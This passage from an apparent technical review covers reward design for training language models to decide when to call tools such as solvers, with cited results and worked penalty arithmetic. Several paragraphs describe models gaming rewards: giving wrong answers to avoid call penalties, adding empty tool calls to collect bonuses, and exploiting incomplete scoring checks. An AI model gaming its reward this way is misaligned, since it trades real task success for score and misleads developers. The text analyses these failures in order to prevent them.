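Training can discourage unnecessary solver calls by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward for each call. If a correct plan earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a call is worthwhile when it raises the probability of a correct plan by more than λ. The penalty should therefore equal c / L, where c is the cost of a call and L is the loss from a mistake. If a call costs 10 euros and a mistake costs 500 euros, λ should be 0.02.

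A penalty of 0.2 would be far too high. In the earlier example, the solver cut the error rate by 12 percentage points, from 20% to 8%. A model trained with this penalty would learn to plan alone, even though a 10-euro call would save 60 euros in expected losses.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* used a much smaller penalty. A right answer earned 1, minus 0.05 for each tool call, and a wrong one earned −1. Across three mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.7 calls with this reward, compared with 5.1 when trained with a reward for correct answers alone. Its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, mostly because of a drop from 40.0% to 35.8% on AIME 2024, a test of hard contest problems. For the 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

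Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, used a penalty that depends on the number of calls. Their method is called OTC, for optimal tool calls. In the OTC-PPO version, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

cos(mπ / (2m + k)),

where m is the number of calls and k is the most allowed. With k = 4, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four.

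Even this fairly mild reduction would be too large for the event plans. Planning alone succeeds 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.80. Using the solver once succeeds 92% of the time, but the reduction brings the average reward down to 0.92 × 0.866, or about 0.797. The model would get slightly more reward by planning alone, even though it would make 12 more mistakes per 100 requests.

The OTC-GRPO version compares several attempts at the same problem. It gives the full reward to a correct answer that uses no more tool calls than the best correct attempt found so far. If no attempt has succeeded without a call, a correct answer that uses one call gets the full reward. But after a single lucky success without a tool, correct answers that use one no longer get the full reward for that problem.

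The table compares OTC with training that rewards correct answers but doesn't penalise calls. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the average number of calls.

| Version, model and test | No penalty | OTC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTC-PPO, Qwen2.5-3B, factual questions with search | 40.3 (1.7) | 35.5 (1.0) |
| OTC-PPO, Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions with search | 44.9 (3.3) | 44.6 (1.0) |
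| OTC-GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B, factual questions with search | 40.4 (1.4) | 44.4 (1.0) |
| OTC-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions with search | 39.9 (1.7) | 44.4 (1.0) |
| OTC-GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 with code | 23.3 (2.3) | 20.0 (1.1) |
| OTC-GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 with code | 26.7 (2.1) | 23.3 (0.8) |

The method removed many calls that weren't helping. The largest loss was on the smallest search model, which probably knew the fewest answers. The losses on AIME 2025 are one problem out of 30, so they could easily be due to chance.

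Whether a reward adds or multiplies its scores for efficiency and correctness also matters. When Wang and colleagues added the two, models could get a higher reward by making fewer calls and answering wrongly, because a wrong answer with no calls still received the full reward for efficiency. Multiplying the two prevents this by giving every wrong answer a score of 0.

### Small penalties that training magnifies

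A small penalty per call can still have a large effect. Methods such as GRPO score each attempt at a problem by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are all correct and use 0, 1, 1 and 2 calls. Their scores are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, whether each call costs 0.05 or 0.0005. The model learns to avoid the answer with two calls even though it was correct.

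*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) keeps efficiency and correctness separate and limits how much efficiency can change an attempt's score. It also penalises tool calls only in correct answers to easy problems, in proportion to sin(πN / 2N_max), where N is the number of calls and N_max is the limit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average calls on school mathematics fell from 0.83 to 0.02, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, the model still made 1.45 calls per problem, down from 2.02, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%.

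A problem counts as "easy" if more than 20% of the model's attempts succeed with the tool available, so a budget problem that the model can only handle with a solver could count as easy. The limit on the penalty should still keep it from discouraging necessary calls, because a correct answer with a call scores higher than a wrong answer without one.

Fang and Sun also tested the penalty without their limit on a smaller model. Calls on AIME 2025 fell from 0.97 to 0.27 per problem, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. With the limit, accuracy stayed at 26.7%. The drop without the limit fits the worry about under-delegation, but it is only two problems, and the same penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 30.0%.

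*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training may discourage a model from trying tools at all. The solver programs a model writes at that stage often fail, so it would be penalized for calls before they helped much. It therefore seems sensible to teach the model to use the solver first, as SAT-RL does with its worked examples, and penalize calls only afterward.

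### Deciding which calls were unnecessary

A flat penalty on tool calls also applies to calls that the model needed. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead uses GPT-5 Nano to judge whether each call was necessary, based on the question, the tool and the input, and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each call judged unnecessary. This avoids penalizing useful calls, but the criterion is whether "a competent model" would need the tool. A weak model may need a calculator for a sum that a competent one could do alone, and this reward would penalize it for using one.

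Other methods base the decision on the model's own results. Before reinforcement learning begins, *ToolVision* (2026) counts how often a model answers questions about images correctly without a tool. It then gives an extra reward for successful tool use, which is larger when the model needed more help, and does not penalise direct answers. The counts could become outdated as the model improves.

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) instead train a critic, a second component that learns from the model's attempts where the model's knowledge is sufficient. The method assigns credit to separate parts of an attempt, so an unnecessary search can count against the model even if the final answer is right. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory, it searched 53% less often and was 9.8 percentage points more accurate than a model trained with Search-R1,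 an earlier method for training models to search. The overall improvement was 1.4 times as large for a 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that smaller models gain more from this training.

*VisualToolAgent (VisTA)* (2025) comes closest to measuring both p and q. It compares answers to questions about images with and without the chosen tools. The agent that picks the tools gets a positive reward if the answer with them is correct, 0 if the answer is wrong both ways, and −0.5 if the tools spoil an answer that would have been right. A similar reward for solver calls would discourage them on requests that the model tends to mistranslate, but it would also need a small penalty for calls that make no difference.

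As Wu and colleagues argued, utility is harder to predict than need, and the classifiers that they trained to predict it were not reliable.

### Rewards for making calls

Rewarding tool calls directly creates the opposite problem to penalising them, because a model can earn reward for calls it doesn't need. If a response earns an extra 0.1 for including at least one call that runs, a model that already knows the answer can add an empty call to collect it. If every such call earns 0.1, ten empty calls earn as much as a correct answer worth 1.

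Some methods compare each call with a reference list. *MATCH* (2026) gives no credit for correct inputs to the wrong tool, and it penalises a response that leaves out a required call. Extra calls are neither rewarded nor penalised, so the reward discourages under-delegation much more than over-delegation.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) addresses both missed and unnecessary tool calls. It rewards the required calls and penalizes extra ones only when the total exceeds (1 + β) × n, where n is the number of calls in the reference answer. With β = 0.5, a model can make up to six calls without penalty on a task that needs four. The training also includes tasks that need no tool, where making no calls earns a reward of 1 and making any call earns 0. But a fixed reference answer can't account for differences between models, since one may need a solver for a request that another can handle alone.

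Studies that address both overuse and underuse of tools are still fairly unusual. In *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, Chen, Dong and Dou (2026) address too few calls, too many calls, and excessive reasoning after a result arrives. They say that earlier work has concentrated on overuse.

### Tests with hard constraints

SAT-RL has the most relevant test of solver use. Its puzzles have strict rules, and the sliding-tile puzzles also require a sequence of moves. However, none of the reported results involves budgets, staff timetables or delivery routes, and the reinforcement learning prompts gave the model no choice about whether to use a solver.

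The evidence on training models to hold back from using tools comes from tasks other than planning. OTC and AdaTIR were tested on mathematics and search, the training in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* used only mathematics, and Kumar and colleagues used factual questions. ToolVision and VisTA dealt with images. These methods could be adapted to planning, but their results don't show how well a model would learn to recognise a timetabling problem that needs a solver.

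### Training data for both sides of the boundary

Training a model to decide when to delegate would need pairs of requests that look alike but call for different decisions. Otherwise, the model could learn a superficial rule, such as calling a solver whenever a request mentions money. The organiser's table provides small examples. Suppose a model always starts with the most popular activity and so chooses A and B, for 160 visitors. All the requests below allow 10 volunteer hours.

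| Request | Is A and B a correct answer? | What the model should learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most visitors for 900 euros | Yes | Plan alone |
| Most visitors for 1,000 euros | No, B, C and E bring 175 | Use the solver |
| At least 150 visitors for 1,000 euros | Yes | Plan alone |
| At least 170 visitors for 1,000 euros | No, only B, C and E are enough | Use the solver |

A strong current model could list all 32 choices, so it would need harder training pairs. Sun and colleagues labelled the tasks in When2Tool by whether the model failed without a tool. For planning, the model should also try every request with the solver.

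These measurements take many attempts. If a model's true error rates are 20% alone and 8% with a solver, 20 attempts each way would estimate the 12-point difference with a standard error of about 11 points, which is too uncertain to label a single request. With 200 attempts each way, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Developers could instead pool similar requests or start with those where the difference is large. At the costs Pati and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, 20 attempts each way on 1,000 requests would cost about $8,600.

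Reinforcement learning could avoid fixed labels by using the costs directly. With a 500-euro mistake and a 10-euro solver call, the rewards would be:

- 1 for a right answer without the solver
- 0.98 for a right answer with it
- 0 for a wrong answer without the solver
- −0.02 for a wrong answer with it.

Suppose a correct plan earns a reward of 1, an incorrect plan earns 0, and calling the solver subtracts 0.02. If the error rates are 20% alone and 8% with the solver, planning alone earns 0.80 on average and delegating earns 0.90. If they are 1% and 3%, planning alone earns 0.99 and delegating earns 0.95. The same reward therefore trains the model to delegate in the first case and plan alone in the second. The penalty for a useless call is small, but the training method would still have to avoid magnifying it when all the attempts are correct.

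The scoring program also needs the correct answer. If it checked only the organiser's cost and hours, A and B would earn full marks on every request, and the model would learn to do without the solver. When a request asks for the best plan, the program should compare the answer with a proven optimum. It should accept "no plan exists" only when a solver has proved it from a formalization that someone has checked.

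The training data should include questions a solver can't settle, such as whether an open day sounds welcoming, and requests with missing facts, where the model should ask for them. The test should then use kinds of constraint absent from training and compare the trained model with two simple policies: always using the solver and never using it. If the trained model can't beat the better of the two after accounting for the resources used by solver calls, developers might as well use that policy.
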